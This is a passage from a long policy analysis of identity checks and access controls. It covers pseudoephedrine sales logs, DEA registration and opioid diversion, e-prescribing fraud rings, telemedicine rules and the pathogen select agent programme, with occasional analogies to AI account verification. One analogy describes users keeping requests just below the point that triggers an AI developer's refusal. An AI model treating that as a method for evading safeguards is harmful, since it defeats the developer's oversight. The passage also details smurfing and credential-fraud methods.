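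| Mississippi (prescription from 2010) | 359 | 182 | 960 | 321 | 2 |
| Oregon (prescription from 2006) | 232 | 43 | 17 | 11 | 7 |
| Washington (tracking from late 2011) | 547 | 240 | 70 | 33 | 6 |
| Alabama (tracking from 2011) | 529 | 249 | 673 | 293 | 112 |
| Louisiana (tracking from 2010) | 144 | 54 | 163 | 70 | 11 |

Meth lab incidents rose in the three states that had tracked sales electronically the longest. Kentucky had 310 incidents in 2007, the year before its log began, and 1,758 in 2011. These counts exaggerate the growth in meth production, because a one-bottle lab makes very little. Still, the logs were meant to keep the ingredient away from meth makers and failed to do so in those years.

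### Straw buyers and false names

A smurf is a straw buyer with a genuine ID who stays within the purchase limit. Organisers have recruited students, homeless people and the elderly. A box that costs $7 or less can resell for $30 to $100, which leaves organisers plenty of money to pay them. The log doesn't block these purchases because each buyer is within the limit, just as an identity check at sign-up cannot stop a verified user from reselling an AI account.

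Some rings also used false names. In 2012, after a routine traffic stop, Tennessee police identified a group of at least eight people who had used more than 70 false IDs over nine months. The group had bought over 664 grams of pseudoephedrine, and the log had blocked only one purchase, of 2.4 grams. Eight people using their own names could legally have bought about 650 grams in that time, so the false IDs may have added little to the total. But they hid that the same few people were buying the maximum month after month. They would also have helped anyone barred from buying because of a past conviction for making methamphetamine.

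False names also weakened the log as evidence. Prosecutors came to prefer eyewitnesses or surveillance to confirm who had made a purchase, which took far more police time than searching a database.

NPLEx blocked about 435,000 purchases in 11 states in 2011, just under 3% of attempts. That figure is weak evidence of how common smurfing is, because a careful ring stays within the limits. The Consumer Healthcare Products Association (CHPA), whose members make these medicines, claimed that smurfing and false IDs were uncommon in Tennessee, citing a 5% fall in the number of separate buyers in a year. But that fall does not show how many of the remaining buyers were smurfs. The claim appears in *2014 Follow-up Report*, a review for the state's financial watchdog (Mattson, 2014).

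### Blocking a sale or watching the buyer

Before they joined NPLEx, Indiana and Tennessee used systems that let police see who had bought too much. Exceeding the limit was an offence, so police could arrest the buyer or get a warrant to search a home that might contain a lab. NPLEx blocked sales that would exceed the limit, so police lost those grounds for a warrant. Officers in both states told GAO that investigations had become slower and took more work. Mattson reports that Tennessee's intelligence system flagged 18% fewer suspicious sales in 2013, and that officials found suspicious buyers harder to identify under NPLEx.

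However, watching purchases had not kept the number of labs down. Tennessee's incidents rose from 603 to 2,326 before the state joined NPLEx in January 2012, while police were still getting those leads. It is unclear whether blocking sales did better, because from 2011 to 2012 the state's own database recorded an increase from 1,687 incidents to 1,811, while the federal database recorded a fall from 2,339 to 1,717.

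Police can also combine the two methods. NPLEx can send an email when a named person buys the medicine, and a Tennessee task force used one of these alerts to catch someone who was supplying a methamphetamine maker in Mississippi. The alerts work only for people police already suspect. An AI developer can likewise refuse a request and keep a record of it for investigators, but a user who learns what triggers a refusal can keep requests just short of that point, as smurfs do with purchase limits.

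### Whether prescriptions closed the labs

Mississippi's lab incidents fell by 66% from their 2009 peak to 2011. GAO estimated that the prescription rule had cut Oregon's rate of incidents by over 90%, using a statistical model that adjusted for factors such as police numbers, drug arrests and distance from Mexico. Police in both states also credited the rule.

The Oregon result is doubtful. Incidents there had already dropped by 63% between 2004 and 2005, before the rule took effect. From 2005 to 2011 they fell by 95%, but they also fell by 76% to 94% in the four neighbouring states, none of which required a prescription. Washington's fall was almost identical to Oregon's. GAO's second method also suggested that the rule had helped, but the model fit Oregon's earlier data too poorly to show by how much.

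Two studies from 2012 disagreed with GAO about Oregon. *Changing over-the-counter ephedrine and pseudoephedrine products to prescription only* (Cunningham, Callaghan and colleagues, 2012) found no significant effect, because seizures had largely bottomed out months before the rule and had little further to fall. *Requiring a Prescription for Cold Medicine Has Not Reduced Meth Use*, published by the Cascade Policy Institute, an Oregon think tank, also found that the rule had not reduced methamphetamine use. The medicine makers' association funded that study, as CHPA (2012) acknowledged. The floor effect is a better reason to doubt GAO's finding on Oregon than anything in the industry-funded study.

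Mississippi is a better test because it had plenty of labs when its rule began. But its 66% fall in incidents is partly misleading, because federal money for cleaning up labs was unavailable from February to October 2011. Police had to report an incident to the federal database only when that money paid for the clean-up, so many incidents in 2011 probably went unrecorded. Incidents also fell by 54% to 57% between 2009 and 2011 in Alabama, Arkansas and Louisiana, which did not have Mississippi's rule, although Arkansas tightened its own rules in 2011.

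The 2012 study by Cunningham and colleagues largely avoids this problem, because its data end in early 2011. They found that Mississippi's rule cut lab seizures by 28.9 a month, or 50.2%, with no comparable decline in nearby states. This is the best evidence that the prescription requirement closed labs.

Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker (2015) later found a larger effect in *Is Mississippi's prescription-only precursor control law a prescription to decrease the production*. They compared Mississippi with a "synthetic" Mississippi, a weighted mix of other places whose past resembled the real state's. Over two years, police seized 766 small labs in Mississippi, 77% fewer than the 3,403 in the synthetic version. They repeated the analysis for each other state as if it had passed the law, and none showed an effect as large. But Tennessee, Kentucky, Missouri and the District of Columbia made up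 almost all of the mix, while Alabama, Arkansas and Louisiana had no weight in it. A comparison with those three neighbours would probably have produced a smaller figure.

*Pseudoephedrine Prescription Laws in Oregon and Mississippi* (2015), a review by the consultancy Carnevale Associates, called the link between the laws and the decline in labs "spurious". The review used no significance tests, and some of its reasons concern methamphetamine use and deaths, which can rise while local labs close. Its criticism is fair for Oregon but goes too far for Mississippi, where the law seems likely to have cut the number of labs by about half in its first months.

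### Leaks across the state line

Buyers who did not want to see a doctor could drive to another state. People with Mississippi IDs made more than 172,000 purchases in Alabama, Louisiana and Tennessee from the time each state joined NPLEx until July 2012. Many of them may have had colds, but local police believed that a good deal of the medicine went to labs. Whenever police in Oregon could trace a lab's pseudoephedrine, it had come from a neighbouring state. Arkansas and Alabama later stopped Mississippi residents from buying there without a prescription.

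Local rules had the same weakness. Dozens of Missouri towns and counties, most of them in the south-east of the state, required prescriptions. Incidents fell by nearly half in the south-east, while the state total rose by 7% between 2010 and 2011. Mattson adds that the rules seemed less effective in three counties near St Louis, where people could still buy the medicine without a prescription.

Police in Oregon and Mississippi knew of no lab that had obtained pseudoephedrine through a forged prescription, a corrupt doctor or visits to several doctors. In one Missouri county, investigators found prescribed medicine at three or more labs, but no sign of forgery or improper prescribing. The doctors' record is good, but few methamphetamine makers had reason to deceive them when there was an easier source across the border.

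### Stricter limits without a doctor

Some states kept the identity check and lowered the amount each person could buy. The federal limit allows a person about 108 grams a year. In July 2012 Kentucky set an annual limit of 24 grams without a prescription, so a smurfing ring buying all year would need four or five times as many people to get the same amount. Lab incidents there fell by 52% between 2012 and 2013. Tennessee set an annual limit of 28.8 grams in 2014, and incidents fell by 42.5% that year.

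Freeman and colleagues conclude that strict annual limits and the Arkansas approach described below may be the best compromise. The evidence for the limits is promising but thin, because meth labs were declining across the country. Between 2012 and 2014, lab incidents fell by 53% in Kentucky, which had an annual limit, and by 47% in Missouri, which had no statewide one, though many Missouri towns required prescriptions.

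Since 2011, Arkansas has required pharmacists to decide whether a customer has a legitimate medical need before selling pseudoephedrine without a prescription, and has limited these sales to people with Arkansas or military identification. Purchases dropped from 975,060 in 2009 to 120,435 in 2014, and lab incidents from 671 to 43. Electronic tracking alone had not prevented an earlier rise there. Some of the later fall reflects the wider decline, and large retailers such as Walmart responded to the law by asking for prescriptions. Even so, requiring pharmacists to consider the customer's purpose seems to have been a much stronger barrier than requiring them only to scan a card.

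### Imports replaced the local drug

Closing labs did not make methamphetamine scarce. Cunningham and colleagues found no effect on its price in Mississippi, which a serious shortage should have raised. They think imports probably replaced what the labs had made. About 80% of the methamphetamine that Americans used already came from Mexico, and the small labs produced at most 200 doses a batch.

Methamphetamine production shifted back toward small American labs when Mexico restricted pseudoephedrine imports in 2008 and 2009. In Oregon, methamphetamine deaths rose from 2007 and reached their highest level in 2014, according to Carnevale Associates, even though police found only seven labs that year.

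The prescription rule still prevented harm from local labs, which imported methamphetamine does not cause. Labs explode, burn the people in them and contaminate homes. Tennessee removed 1,625 children from homes with labs between 2007 and 2011, at a cost of about $70 million in foster care. Oregon had removed no child from a home with an active lab since 2007. But these benefits are small compared with the total harm from the drug. Cunningham and colleagues cite national estimates for 2005 of $29 million for clean-up and environmental costs and $32 million for injuries and deaths from labs, out of a total cost of $23 billion.

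### What the prescription rule cost patients

Pseudoephedrine sales in Mississippi, including prescriptions, fell from about 749,000 packages in 2009 to 191,000 in 2011. If all the lost sales had been to people with colds, many of them should have switched to phenylephrine, a decongestant that cannot be used to make methamphetamine. But phenylephrine sales fell by 4%. Some of the former buyers were therefore probably supplying labs, though others may have gone without a decongestant or thought phenylephrine did not work. Manufacturers also recalled several phenylephrine products during this period, which makes the figures harder to interpret.

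GAO could not put a value on the loss to patients, though uninsured patients were likely to pay the most. Pharmacy boards received few complaints, and many people got prescriptions by phone or fax without an appointment. Doctors' associations in both states reported little extra work. However, nobody had surveyed patients since the rules began, and patients who go without the medicine do not usually complain to a pharmacy board.

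The industry's estimates were much higher. Freeman and colleagues describe a CHPA-funded report that predicted $59 million in extra costs but gave little evidence of how it reached that figure. According to The Tan Sheet's *Research Refutes Rx-Only Pseudoephedrine Requirements*, that was the annual cost for Oklahoma alone. CHPA spent an average of nearly $1.4 million a year on lobbying from 2010 to 2015, and no state followed Mississippi during that period. Its members paid for the electronic log and made money from every sale it allowed, including sales to smurfs.

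Identity checks also burden law-abiding buyers. People with year-round allergies can run into an annual limit of 24 grams, which lasts only 100 days at the maximum dose. The log also stores the purchases of millions of people who have done nothing wrong. According to a summary from the Oregon Legislature, the state's legislators discussed privacy and police access to the log when they considered adopting NPLEx.

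### Oregon returns to the identity check

Oregon's House voted 54 to 4 in April 2021 to end the prescription requirement. The Senate agreed by 27 votes to 2, the Portland Tribune reported. Few legislators seem to have thought the requirement had failed. "It worked," said Bill Post, the Republican who managed the bill, according to Hermiston Herald's *Bill erasing requirement for pseudoephedrine prescription passes House* (2021). Since January 2022, adults have been able to buy the medicine with photo ID, subject to an electronic check. Oregon Legislature's *Oregon Laws 2022* (2022) limits purchases to 3.6 grams at a time and 9 grams in 30 days.

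Supporters of the prescription rule feared the labs would return. The Washington Examiner's *Oregon bill would legalize over the counter ephedrine* quotes a warning of "a resurgence of local toxic meth labs", but reports that some police supported the change. CHPA (2021) welcomed the vote and called Oregon the last state to drop the requirement, which means Mississippi had dropped it too.

No published lab counts appear to cover the years since the change. A large increase in labs would suggest that the prescription rule had still been preventing some of them. Continued low counts would be harder to interpret, because they could mean either that the electronic log is effective or that buying imported methamphetamine is still easier than making the drug.

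## The US register for controlled drugs: nearly everyone qualified gets in

The pseudoephedrine logs record who buys a drug. For opioid painkillers, stimulants and other controlled medicines, the DEA also registers everyone in the supply chain, including importers, manufacturers, distributors, pharmacies and prescribers. The drugs may pass only between registrants until they reach a patient. The Justice Department Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019) calls this a "closed system of distribution".

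Anyone with the right state licence can apply to join the register, so it is a form of identity verification. It is far larger than any AI company's programme. In February 2004 it had 1,151,493 registrants, according to Drug Topics' *Who is registered to handle controlled substances?* (2004). It now has more than two million, about 1.9 million of them medical practitioners, according to DEA's *Diversion News* (2026).

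### What the DEA checks

A practitioner pays $888 for a registration that lasts three years. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Registration Process for Medical Practitioners* (2026) describes how the DEA handles a new application. A specialist checks the applicant's Social Security number, address and state licence, and runs a background check. If anything worrying turns up, the specialist must pass the application to an investigator. Otherwise the specialist approves it, generally without a supervisor's review.

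This is stricter than what the watchdog found in 2019, when the DEA did not run background checks on all new applicants and mostly trusted them to disclose past crimes and lost licences. Someone who bought a company that owned a pharmacy could also take over the pharmacy's registration without telling the DEA.

The DEA had 81 specialists in July 2025. Over the three years to September 2024, specialists reviewed about 672,000 applications. With a staff of that size, each would have reviewed about 11 per working day on top of their other duties. The DEA's software approved another 1.5 million renewals without a specialist or investigator reviewing them. Officials could not find any record that the agency had assessed the risk of approving renewals this way.

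Even so, obviously unqualified registrants seem to be rare. The auditors looked up 300 practitioners and found that 297 had active state licences. Eight had arrests and periods of probation on their state records, and specialists had referred only two of these for the further review that the DEA requires. The DEA later examined the other six and found no misconduct involving controlled drugs. The auditors did not choose the 300 at random, so their result is only a rough guide, but a larger check by GAO in 2016 had a similar result. It found that 864 of 1.4 million registrants (about 0.06%) were potentially ineligible or posed a higher risk, for example because they were dead, in prison or without state authority to handle the drugs.

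The DEA knows much less about what practitioners do after they register. The law that abolished the buprenorphine waiver also requires them to complete eight hours of training on addiction, but they confirm that they have done so by ticking a box. In April 2025 the agency had fewer than 700 investigators for 1.9 million practitioners, or about one for every 2,700, and in its plan for routine inspections it had not set a number of practitioners to inspect. Investigations usually began with a complaint or a tip. The DEA included some practitioners in its 2026 plan, but did not show the auditors how it chose the number.

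### How registered suppliers fed the opioid crisis

In 1996 Purdue Pharma introduced OxyContin, a slow-release form of the opioid oxycodone. Users soon learned that crushing a tablet released the whole dose at once. OxyContin prescriptions for non-cancer pain rose from about 670,000 in 1997 to 6.2 million in 2002. Some came from "pill mills", clinics that supplied large amounts of painkillers without a medical reason. America's rate of opioid overdose deaths rose from nearly 3 per 100,000 people in 2000 to 15 in 2017, although heroin and illegally made fentanyl caused much of the later increase.

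A pill mill could operate within the closed system, with registered doctors writing its prescriptions, registered pharmacies filling them and registered distributors supplying the pharmacies. The DEA also sets a yearly quota for how much of each of the most tightly controlled drugs manufacturers may produce. It raised the oxycodone quota from 34,482 kilograms in 2002 to 153,750 in 2013, and made its first large cut only in 2017. The agency had told congressional auditors that it struggled to find a level that met medical need and still limited abuse.

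Manufacturers and distributors must report suspicious orders to the DEA, such as a pharmacy's request for far more oxycodone than usual. In 2008 the agency set up a database for these reports. The watchdog found that it contained reports from only eight of about 1,400 companies. Those eight had agreed to send their reports to headquarters. The others were supposed to report to local DEA offices, which did not enter the reports in the database. When the watchdog asked for those reports, the agency could not find them, so nobody can work out how many suspicious orders the companies failed to report and how many the DEA received and lost.

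The DEA also had records of ordinary sales, because about 1,100 manufacturers and distributors report their shipments of the most tightly controlled drugs to a database called ARCOS. These reports can reveal a pharmacy that buys much more than its neighbours. Some companies reported monthly and others quarterly. Officials waited for a full year of data before picking targets, so a pharmacy that started buying heavily in early 2018 might not come to their attention until 2019. The database also left out nine opioid compounds, including tramadol, which Florida's medical examiners had detected in 949 people who died of overdoses.

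Investigators got results when they pursued unusual volumes. From 2013 to 2016, one DEA field division went after pharmacies that dispensed large amounts of pills. It secured the surrender of 134 registrations and began proceedings to revoke 24 more. The manager in charge felt that her superiors did not appreciate the work, because it was not on the annual list of inspections that headquarters used to judge each office. The surrenders suggest that the DEA could have acted against many more suspect pharmacies without new legal powers. They do not prove that diversion fell, since customers could have moved to other pharmacies.

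### Slow suspensions and quick returns

To revoke a registration, the DEA issues an order to show cause, which sets out the alleged violations. The registrant can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, who recommends a decision to the head of the agency. Meanwhile, the registrant can keep prescribing or selling. The DEA can stop the supply at once only with an immediate suspension order, which requires an imminent danger to public health or safety. The DEA came to use these orders rarely, according to the watchdog's counts.

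| Fiscal year | Immediate suspension orders | Orders to show cause |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 38 | 65 |
| 2011 | 59 | 65 |
| 2012 | 45 | 55 |
| 2013 | 14 | 43 |
| 2014 | 8 | 32 |
| 2015 | 5 | 62 |
| 2016 | 10 | 56 |
| 2017 | 6 | 79 |

Part of the drop came from the end, in 2012, of two large operations against pill mills in Florida, which had produced 63 of the suspensions. Yet the DEA issued only one suspension in the state over the next five years. Officials had also become more cautious after a judge temporarily blocked the suspension of Cardinal Health, a large distributor, in February 2012. The judge let the suspension go ahead later that month, but criticised the DEA for not presenting all its evidence at the start. A 2016 law raised the standard of proof for immediate suspensions, but it did not cause the fall, which happened three years earlier.

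Investigators and the agency's lawyers also worked badly together. In March 2015 investigators asked for an immediate suspension of a California doctor who, according to text messages they had obtained, was giving opioids to three addicted patients in exchange for sex. The lawyers replied that the file did not include the prescriptions or the patients' records. The investigators took the case to federal prosecutors instead, and the doctor eventually went to prison. But he kept his DEA registration until November 2016, 20 months after the request.

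Cases that went through the full process could take longer still. From 2010 to 2017, the head of the DEA took an average of 302 days to decide a case after receiving the judge's recommendation. The average fell from 440 days in 2011 to 103 in 2017, though the 2017 figure covers only four cases and leaves out any still undecided.

Even after the DEA revoked a registration, the former registrant could apply again the next day, and the agency then had to prove that it should refuse. One doctor whose registration had been revoked for serious misconduct moved to another state, applied to a different DEA office and got a new registration over the first office's objections. Putting the burden of proof on the agency protects doctors from losing their livelihood on weak evidence, but it makes less sense when the agency has just proved its case for revocation.

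### Prescription databases and patients cut off

ARCOS records which drugs a pharmacy buys but not which patients receive them. States fill this gap with databases called prescription drug monitoring programs, which record the prescriber and the patient for controlled drugs that pharmacies dispense. A doctor can check whether someone else is already prescribing oxycodone to a new patient. An investigator can look for a prescriber whose habits have suddenly changed, as Christopher Clough's did when Insys began to pay him.

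The sodium oxybate pharmacy could check every American patient in one place, whereas each state runs its own prescription database. In 2019 the DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that some states limited or prohibited federal investigators' access to these databases. The limits protect patients' medical privacy, but they also mean the DEA can register a doctor nationally without being able to see what that doctor prescribes.

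Opioid prescriptions dropped by more than 36% between January 2017 and August 2019, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Drug Enforcement Administration allowed huge growth in painkiller supply* (2019). The drop is one sign that tighter controls had an effect, but it is weak evidence that monitoring reduced diversion. The DEA was cutting production quotas at the same time, and doctors had other reasons to be careful, including new medical guidelines and the fear of prosecution. The figure also combines pill mills' prescriptions with those for patients in severe pain.

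Some of those patients lost treatment they needed. In April 2019 the FDA warned doctors against suddenly stopping opioids for patients physically dependent on them, after reports of severe withdrawal, uncontrolled pain and suicide. A patient whose doctor stops prescribing may also turn to illegal drugs. A presidential commission cited the hypothesis that scarcer and more expensive prescription opioids had contributed to the rise of heroin and illicit fentanyl. If that hypothesis is right, a regulator could record less diversion of registered drugs while more people died of overdoses.

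### Signing a prescription electronically

Someone with a stolen pad of paper prescriptions could get round the register by posing as a registered doctor. DEA staff told the watchdog about rings of dealers, medical workers and "runners" who took fraudulent prescriptions to local pharmacies. DEA's *Electronic Prescriptions for Controlled Substances* (2010) allowed doctors to start sending these prescriptions electronically, under rules for proving their identity.

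eCFR's *Requirements for obtaining an authentication credential* requires a doctor in private practice to get a two-factor credential from an approved company, which must first confirm the doctor's identity. The two factors might be a password and a physical token, or a token and a fingerprint. A hospital may check its own doctors' identities, using government photo identification. eCFR's *Additional requirements for two-factor authentication* requires the doctor to use the credential to sign a prescription, so logging in to the software is not enough.

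The rules also limit what one dishonest employee can do. Under eCFR's *Requirements for establishing logical access control*, each practice must name at least two people to manage access to the prescribing software, and at least one must be a registered prescriber with a credential. A doctor who discovers that a token is missing has one business day to report it. According to eCFR, a doctor who doesn't may be responsible for any prescriptions someone else signs with it.

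These measures make a stolen pad or password much less useful. DEA staff considered paper prescriptions far less secure than electronic ones, though they gave the watchdog no estimate of how much fraud the electronic system had prevented. In 2019 the DEA still had not made electronic prescribing compulsory, because some small pharmacies lacked the computer systems for it. New York and several other states did require it. CMS, which runs Medicare, now generally requires it for controlled drugs covered by Medicare's prescription plans. Forgers can still use paper at pharmacies that accept both kinds of prescription.

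### Criminals who enrolled as doctors

Between September 2020 and May 2023, Benjamin Washington and his accomplices got valid credentials in doctors' names, according to *Maryland Man Sentenced to More Than 5 Years in Federal Prison* from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Central District of California. They collected the personal details and DEA registration numbers of dozens of doctors, obtained fake driving licences in the doctors' names, and bribed phone company employees to transfer the doctors' numbers to phones the group controlled. They then used the licences and phone numbers to open electronic prescribing accounts.

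The group issued at least 5,600 fraudulent prescriptions, including some for oxycodone and codeine cough syrup. One member talked to a pharmacy technician to learn how real doctors prescribed, so the group's prescriptions would not stand out. Accomplices collected the drugs from pharmacies across the country and sold them. In January 2026 a judge sentenced Washington to 65 months in prison.

The doctors' own tokens could not have prevented this, because the group never needed them. A two-factor credential shows that the person signing is the person who enrolled, so if an impostor enrolled, it protects the impostor's account. OpenAI's hardware keys have the same limitation. One possible remedy is to notify the real doctor at an address the DEA already has, since text messages would have gone to Washington's phones.

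Other criminals have used similar methods. Colton Neal used one doctor's name and identification number on a telehealth platform for about a year and advertised on a darknet forum, according to *Brooksville Man Sentenced To Prison For Electronic Prescribing Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Middle District of Florida. 404 Media's *How Hackers Dox Doctors to Order Mountains of Oxy and Adderall* found people offering access to doctors' ordering tools in crime-focused chat groups.

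One compromised doctor's account may supply many buyers. In the largest alleged scheme, described in DEA's *FL Man Who Allegedly Commandeered E-Prescribing Privileges of Doctors Charged* (2024), prosecutors accuse Devin Magarian, then 21, and his associates of using doctors' credentials to issue tens of thousands of prescriptions. Magarian allegedly announced on the messaging app Telegram when a doctor's account was about to become available, so that customers could place orders. Runners then allegedly collected the drugs, typically under invented patient names. DEA's announcement does not give a verdict. It traces the investigation to a February 2023 arrest outside a Long Island pharmacy, where a man had just picked up two prescriptions in other people's names.

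A forger with a paper pad has to write each prescription by hand and runs out of pages, while someone with a fraudulent account can send orders to pharmacies in many states from one computer. Electronic signing may therefore have made successful impersonation less common but increased the damage from each case. The available cases don't show whether total fraud rose or fell, because they include only people investigators caught.

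### A separate registration for telemedicine

Video appointments removed another check, the in-person visit. In 2008 Congress required doctors to see a patient in person at least once before prescribing a controlled drug over the internet. It named the law after Ryan Haight, who died at 18 after taking painkillers he bought from an online pharmacy, prescribed by a doctor who had never examined him. The law also allowed the DEA to create a special registration for doctors who treat patients remotely, but the agency did not do so for 18 years.

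In March 2020 the DEA suspended the visit requirement because of the pandemic, and it later extended the suspension four times. By then many patients depended on the suspension. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit care providers for older people, quotes an estimate based on records from 258 healthcare organisations. These organisations issued 44.6 million prescriptions for controlled drugs in 2024, about 16% of them without an earlier in-person examination.

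In January 2025 the DEA proposed allowing remote prescribing permanently, under strict conditions. For the most tightly controlled medicines, which include stimulants and many opioids, the doctor and patient would have to be in the same state, and no more than half of a doctor's prescriptions could come from remote appointments. Telehealth platforms would need their own registration, and doctors would have to check prescription databases nationwide. The agency received 6,475 comments. The American Psychiatric Association warned that the 50% limit "could lead to significant disruptions in patient care", according to Psychiatric News' *New Rule Allows Controlled Substance Prescribing Via Telehealth* (2026).

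The DEA dropped all four conditions from the final version, *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026), which it published on December 2. It concluded that a nationwide database check was not feasible. Doctors must instead check the databases of their own state, the patient's state, states that share data with either, and any state where they have reason to believe the patient could fill the prescription.

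The rule creates two tiers of registration. One covers less tightly controlled drugs, such as buprenorphine and sedatives. The other adds stimulants and strong opioids, and is open only to seven specialties, including psychiatry, oncology and hospice care (Kuntz, 2026, *Telehealth Stimulant Prescribing Survives the DEA's Final Rule*). Doctors also pay $55 every three years for each state where they have patients. A psychiatrist with patients in ten states would pay $550. A busy practice can afford that, but other doctors may give up states where they have only one or two patients.

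Limiting the higher tier by specialty gives the DEA some evidence of why a doctor needs to prescribe these drugs remotely. It also excludes family doctors who treat attention deficit disorder in rural areas with no psychiatrist, unless they see each patient in person first. The 50% limit would have been cruder, because it would have penalised a careful psychiatrist who works only by video but not a careless one who sees enough patients in the office.

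Dropping the platform registration leaves a larger gap. A telehealth company can influence how its doctors prescribe by how long it makes appointments or how it pays them, but the new registrations apply only to the doctors. If a company pushes hundreds of doctors to prescribe too freely, the DEA may have to build a case against each doctor.

The DEA expects to open applications by June 15, 2027, and doctors who apply by August 15 may keep prescribing by video while they wait for a decision. Pharmacies must start reporting data on these prescriptions in 2028, and doctors in 2032.

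## Pathogens and radioactive material: approved sites, vetted staff and fake companies

The US government watches laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens far more closely than the doctors on the DEA's register. The CDC and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers "select agents and toxins" such as the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague, the Ebola virus and the poison ricin. According to its 2024 annual report, the programme carried out 196 inspections that year and had 230 registered organisations at the end of it. Any organisation may apply, so the programme is a form of identity verification, but only three new ones applied in 2024.

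Licences for radioactive material are far more common, and government investigators have repeatedly posed as buyers to find out whether a fake company could get one.

### A forged letterhead

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with training in microbiology and ties to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from the American Type Culture Collection, a microbe supplier. No law stopped anyone from owning the bacteria (Morse 2015, *Pathogen Security*), but the supplier sold only to established laboratories. Harris therefore faxed false details on a fake letterhead, giving his home address as the laboratory's. The supplier approved the account and shipped the vials. Its staff became suspicious only when Harris phoned to complain about the delivery and described the experiments he was planning. Police found the vials unopened in his car, and he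 pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

Congress passed a law the next year, and from April 1997 laboratories had to register before sending or receiving a listed pathogen, but not to keep one they already had. This became a problem in 2001, when someone mailed anthrax spores that infected 22 people, five of whom died. The FBI asked the CDC which laboratories held the strain in the letters, and the list it got was probably incomplete. Laws passed in 2001 and 2002 extended registration to possession and required a check on each person with access. Morse, who worked at the CDC, had co-chaired the committee that designed the first rules, so he is not a neutral judge of them.

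### What the programme checks

An applicant lists the pathogens it wants, the rooms it will use, the work it plans and everyone who will have access. Inspectors visit before the programme issues a certificate, which the organisation must typically renew at least every three years. The programme keeps checking a laboratory's purpose after certifying it. The certificate covers only the work described in it, and in 2024 the programme approved 960 amendments that needed its review, 551 of which changed the aims of existing research. Laboratories also need approval before each transfer.

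An FBI unit searches government records on each person for anything that bars access by law, such as a serious criminal conviction, illegal drug use or unlawful presence in the country. The result is valid for three years. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval. That year the FBI identified 18 people whom the law barred, about one for every 234 approvals the programme granted. Four appealed, and all lost. There may be few refusals because employers screen out most unsuitable candidates first, or because few people with a criminal record apply for such jobs.

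Laboratories must keep an inventory and report any theft, loss or release immediately. A release can be a spill, a needle injury or a bite from an infected animal. In 2024 the programme received no reports of theft, nine of losses and 273 of releases, none of which made anyone ill. Eight of the losses were record-keeping problems, such as a laboratory destroying a sample without updating its inventory, and the laboratory recovered the missing material in the ninth case. Morse cites a review of reports from 2004 to 2010 that found no thefts and one confirmed loss, which happened during one of 3,412 transfers. The FBI concluded that the package had been destroyed at a shipping company's facility.

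Unregistered laboratories reported 190 of the 273 releases in 2024. These are typically hospital or diagnostic laboratories that find a listed microbe in a patient's sample after staff have handled the sample without special precautions. They accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received medical follow-up. The programme's safety rules therefore seem to protect staff well, but these figures provide little evidence about whether the programme prevents deliberate misuse.

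The absence of thefts is also weaker evidence than it would be for a medicine such as sodium oxybate. An inventory would show that a bottle of the drug was missing, but a thief could take a tiny amount of a microbe and grow more, and an inventory that counts vials could miss the theft. Some people would also have no need to steal, because many of the listed microbes occur in nature and a person with some training could isolate them. Casadevall and Relman, two microbiologists whom Morse cites, argue that the rules do the most good for pathogens that no longer circulate, such as smallpox.

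### What the rules did to research

At the end of 2012 the programme had more than 400 registered organisations and over 13,000 approved people. By the end of 2024 the number of organisations had fallen by more than 40% and the number of people by about a third. The three organisations that withdrew in 2024 said they no longer needed the pathogens, though the burden of the rules may have driven out others. Applications can take years. Of the 15 new applications the programme reviewed in 2024, 12 had arrived in earlier years, including two from 2019. It approved one of those two, and the applicant withdrew the other.

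M. Beatrice Dias and three colleagues tried to measure the rules' effect on science in a 2010 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They counted papers on anthrax and Ebola published before and after 2002, leaving out those the rules would not affect, such as reviews. They compared these counts with the research funding recorded in two databases. As a control, they did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules don't cover. The first two columns of figures come from Morse's account of the study, and the last is calculated from them.

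| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (not covered) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Research became more expensive even where the rules did not apply. If that general increase affected all three organisms equally, costs rose by a further factor of about 3.7 for anthrax research and 1.5 for Ebola research.

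Even those adjusted figures probably overstate how much the rules reduced research efficiency. Morse points out that the study did not allow for changes in the kind of research, the rising price of laboratory animals or the expense of working with them in high-security laboratories. Funding also surged after the anthrax letters, and new money can take years to produce papers. The single comparison organism had no such surge, so it cannot correct for that delay. The study is good evidence that work on these pathogens became less efficient, but not of how much the rules contributed.

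The total number of papers on anthrax and Ebola rose, so The Scientist's headline, *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, overstates the data. More institutions took part, and new researchers entered the field, though many did not stay. International collaboration declined for anthrax but not for Ebola. Researchers told Dias and colleagues that collaboration had become slower and more tedious, particularly with foreign partners, because of limits on moving samples and entering laboratories.

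In surveys from 2004 and 2005, about 40% of researchers said they had spent research money on security upgrades, and over 20% said the rules were affecting their ability to collaborate. In a later survey, 93.4% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these pathogens, though many feared that an accidental violation would damage their careers. Scientists who had already given up the work would be hard to reach with such a survey. Casadevall and Relman suggested that many laboratories destroyed their collections of microbes instead of registering, but nobody has established how many did so or whether the rules were the reason.

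### The anthrax letters and the insider problem

In 2010 the US Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's infectious disease laboratory in Maryland, had sent the 2001 anthrax letters by himself. Ivins had worked with anthrax legitimately for years. He had died by suicide in 2008, before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the case. In 2011 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed the laboratory evidence and found that the science alone could not establish where the spores had come from. The committee did not judge whether Ivins was guilty, but its finding weakened an important part of the case against him.

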